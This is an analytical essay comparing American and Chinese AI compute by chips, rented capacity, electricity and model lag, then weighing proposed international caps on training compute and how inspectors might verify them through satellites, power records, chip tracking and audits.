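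China's stock of AI chips can also be estimated from how much computing its AI industry needs. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that chatbots, video generators, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running continuously. Chips in service are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 of them, and training needs about 128,000 more. The article then assumes that only 20% of China's chips are in operation at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. The author's colleague had independently arrived at 2.7 million by counting chip shipments.

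The agreement is weak evidence for the figure, because the method can also give totals above and below it. The author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the share in operation, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

Rented computing is harder still to assign to a country. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented more than a third of their compute from data centres abroad. Its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that in November a new model put the share at a fifth of all their compute, or a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. The rented compute came to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies that China has about 6 million in all. If nearly all the rented compute is suitable for advanced training, about 3.6 million of that total is suitable. Hindustan Times' *America’s new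 chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts rented compute at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a further fifth.

These shares may soon fall. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to computing power equal to more than about 760 H100s. Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. ChinaTalk estimates that every 10% of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will set back China's supply for advanced training by a little over a month as of the end of 2028. It doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule strictly.

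### Power, training runs and months

Large data centres are easier to see than chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia can supply up to 286 megawatts to its AI computers. The site is one of the largest in China, yet it has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei's chips also do less computation per unit of electricity, so comparing megawatts overstates China's relative computing capacity.

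China appears much closer to the United States when the two are compared by the total electricity their data centres use. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* gives 184–231 terawatt-hours for the United States in 2024 and 140 for China, a US lead of between 1.3 and 1.7 to one. These figures include all data centres, most of which were not training AI.

Comparing each country's largest training run would be more direct, but companies on both sides keep the numbers secret. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up estimates for notable models and finds that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute, but this total gives little indication of the size of either one's largest run. Comparing the largest runs could also be misleading, as two models from early 2025 show. xAI's Grok-3 took more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's R1, released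 in China a month earlier, took about 4 × 10^24, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. The American run was at least 25 times larger, but R1 came close to the best American models in public rankings.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that the top American model led the top Chinese model by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

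Many analysts measure the American lead over China in AI by time. Chinese models have reached each level of performance about seven months after American ones on average, according to Epoch AI figures cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. That figure is based on release dates. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the article adds about two months to the gap.

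The American lead in compute suggests a longer gap. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts, including what the Chinese rent abroad, and that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. A rough calculation gives nearly the same result. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year. A laboratory with a sixteenth of the compute and the same methods would then be log(16) ÷ log(12), or 1.1 years, behind.

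The Institute attributes the difference mainly to distillation, which it thinks gains China about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that copying in general gains more, since Chinese companies can also wait for training data to get cheaper and learn from published or stolen methods. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, denies that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits a new design. If Chinese researchers are more efficient than the Institute assumes, distillation matters less. Anthropic reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, so Chinese models released over the next year should help show how much distillation matters.

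| Measure | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available to the top laboratories | 2026 | about 16 to 1 |
| Chips owned, five American companies against all of China | End of 2025 | about 5–9 to 1 |
| Colossus 2 against Huawei's site | November 2026 | about 14 to 1 |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 2024 | 1.3–1.7 to 1 |
| Released models | 2026 | about 7 months |

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates an even larger gap in new supply, with Huawei producing about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Politicians can choose the measure that suits their argument, citing electricity to warn about China or chips to argue for slowing down. The compute available to each country's top laboratories is the best of these measures for judging how large a model that country could train next. The lag in months is better for judging what each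 country's models can do now.

A lead in months also depends on how fast the field is moving. If algorithms stopped improving and compute still grew fourfold a year, the same 16-fold advantage would eventually amount to a lead of two years instead of 13 months. This is one reason to doubt that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. ChinaTalk gives another, which is that Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from. A slowdown may therefore hold back companies that copy American models, whereas building fewer aircraft would not hold back a rival air force.

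### Four proposed bans, a thousandfold apart

A treaty could limit AI without settling who is ahead, by banning training runs that use more than a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which gave a numerical limit. The lowest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Two others, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, allow a thousand times as much compute.

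| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Approval or licence needed above | Rule for computing clusters |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MIRI | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitored above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Banned above 10^19 FLOP/s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Banned above 10^20 FLOP/s |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, though probably not as a ban. Exceeding it would trigger closer scrutiny, which is how the European Union already uses the figure.

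The two proposals with a limit of 10^27 operations also differ more than they seem to. A cluster capable of 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, would need more than three years at full speed to perform 10^27 operations, while one capable of 10^20 would need less than four months. Under *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit would therefore stop most large training runs long before the limit on total compute did.

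Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a ban on training runs above 10^27 operations would still allow runs more than ten times as large. A ban on runs above 10^24 would rule out a new model the size of DeepSeek's R1.

### The argument for 10^24

MIRI would prefer to limit dangerous capabilities directly, but by the time developers can test for them, it may be too late to contain the model. It also says that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and that scaling laws cannot predict the amount while algorithms and data keep improving. Given this uncertainty, MIRI argues for keeping compute well below the level that might be dangerous.

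MIRI also chose its number to allow for delay, since it expects an agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency triples every year, 10^24 operations would by then achieve what takes up to 9 × 10^24 now. MIRI would therefore also restrict research on algorithms and allow monitored runs to use only methods that existed before the agreement.

Developers would have to declare any run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and get approval in advance, and monitors could pause it. MIRI chose 10^22 so that hobbyists would not break the rules by accident. People could keep using models from before the agreement and train them further with up to 10^23 operations.

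The hardware limit is meant to catch undeclared runs. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at full speed on 16-bit numbers would take 730 days to reach 10^24 operations, long enough that somebody might notice. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, they would take five years. But they would still pass 10^22 operations in less than three weeks, so a cluster too small to be monitored could do a run that the agreement requires its owner to declare. MIRI also concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably find clusters of 16 chips.

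An obvious objection to such a low limit is that it would block useful models. MIRI accepts that today's leading models are not dangerous in the sense that worries it, and that a limit set too low would sacrifice a great deal of value. It proposes exceptions for medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but somebody would have to decide whether each applicant's model qualified.

The agreement would also leave the strongest existing models in use. Their owners could still get better results by using more inference compute, which the agreement's training limits do not cover. This gap seems more serious in late 2026 than when MIRI wrote, because existing models are now much better.

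The ban on research may be the weakest part, because a better algorithm can fit on a sheet of paper and is harder for inspectors to find than chips. If the ban fails, algorithms will keep improving at the usual rate, and the parties will have to keep lowering the compute limit to restrict the same capabilities.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts run the same tests on new models and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than before. If a run of 3 × 10^24 operations matched a score that had previously taken 10^25, for example, the limit could fall to 3 × 10^24. In a treaty between rivals, this would give each side a reason to hide its efficient methods, since revealing them would lower the limit for everyone.

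### What a verifier could observe

The size of the ban determines how small a hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need for a forbidden run, at 40% of an H100's 16-bit speed:

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
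| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can usually find clusters of 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. They cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in a set of satellite photographs but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel. A government might manage to hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though this would be difficult at the upper end of that range.

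If they are right, inspectors could enforce a ban at 10^27 fairly well, because a cluster small enough to escape notice would take many years to break it. A ban at 10^24 would be harder to enforce, because an undetected cluster of 1,000 chips could break it in a month. MIRI knew this but gave ease of monitoring little weight. The lower limit gives more protection against countries and companies that obey it, but it is harder to be sure that everyone does.

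Inspectors could also count chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Much of the rest belongs to known Chinese firms or smaller buyers, but about a million may have no identifiable owner, enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000. New chips are much easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced ones, and only three firms make the fast memory they need. If tracking began now and the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips would make up only 9% of the total in two years. Even then, a million untraced chips would be enough to break any of the four bans.

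Electricity records can reveal a large computing site by its high and steady demand, but some factories and cold stores have the same pattern. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power monitoring raises a false alarm. He also cites classifiers that distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using data on power, networks and chips from operators who cooperate. If inspectors applied a classifier that was wrong 5% of the time in both directions to 10,000 data centres, ten of which were hiding a training run, it would flag nine or ten of those ten and about 500 of the others. Nobody has properly tested these classifiers on an operator who is trying to mislead them.

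At sites a government has declared, inspectors could watch the chips directly and repeat parts of a training run to check that it produces the model the developer described. Counters inside the chips would be more convenient. Nvidia's H100 already has some, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. According to Ansari, secure counters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to reach enough of the world's chips. They could not support a treaty before about 2032.

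### A 6% error

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose checking how companies divide their compute instead of how large each training run is. For example, a company could promise to cut the compute it uses to make models more capable from 66% to 20% of its total, and use more of its chips to serve customers.

The company would keep a log of every job, with the type of chip, the time it took and the data it used. It would convert the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sort the jobs into research on capabilities and everything else, and publish the result about every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic system. They estimate that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

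That estimate is a judgement about what auditing could achieve, not the result of a trial. It depends on complete logs, an auditor with access to them, and penalties that make executives afraid to publish false figures. It also depends on a workable distinction between research that makes models more capable and research that doesn't, which Dean and Larsen admit is hard to define.

An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm a cut from 66% to 20%, but too large to verify a ban on single training runs. If the 6% refers to all of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could misreport the work of 60,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 12 hours and 10^26 in seven weeks.

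Dean and Larsen wrote about companies, and rival states would face two further problems. Each government would have to let foreigners examine its companies' records, and the audit would cover only the data centres that the government had declared. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless recommends that such limits start domestically and become international as early as possible. Domestic audits would at least show whether the error is close to 6%.

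### Would equal limits fix the lead in place?

China has reason to suspect that limits on compute would make its inferiority permanent, as Japan thought the naval ratios did. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal to slow AI down an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The American company Anthropic has itself given the suspicion some support by describing a window of opportunity to "lock in that lead".

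Whether a limit does so depends on what it makes equal. Suppose country A has 16 million H100-equivalents and country B has one million:

| Limit | A | B | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Both freeze their present totals | 16 million | 1 million | A's lead becomes permanent |
| Equal ceiling at A's level | 16 million | up to 16 million | B may catch up if it can get the chips |
| Equal ceiling at B's level | 1 million | 1 million | A must shut down 15 million |
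| Equal limit on each training run | 16 million | 1 million | Equal largest runs, but A can do 16 times as many |

An equal limit on training runs would remove much of A's advantage in new models if the limit was low enough for B to reach easily. A would keep its advantage in experiments and in serving customers. It would also keep its old models if, as in MIRI's agreement, the limit applied only to new ones. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, neither country could train a replacement for A's best existing models, which might stay ahead for years.

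A ceiling well above the present frontier favors the country that is behind, because the leader reaches it first and then has to stop while the other catches up. A high limit is therefore more attractive to China, and a low one with exceptions for old models is more attractive to the United States, even though both apply the same number to everyone.

Equal ceilings also mean little while one side controls the other's supply of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using this control to offer a bargain modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. States that accepted international inspection of their AI industries could import advanced chips, and others could not. The offer would be worth more to China than a right to build chips that its factories cannot yet make. But Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies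 run the largest training projects themselves, which would leave China in second place even after it had opened its data centres to inspection.

*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends developing better verification technology while extending the American lead, partly to have more leverage in talks. A larger lead could help persuade China to negotiate, but it would also make any freeze at existing levels more unequal, and so harder for China to sign.

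China's government has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese chips, but the companies still want Nvidia's. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and the American government returned the applications without acting on them.
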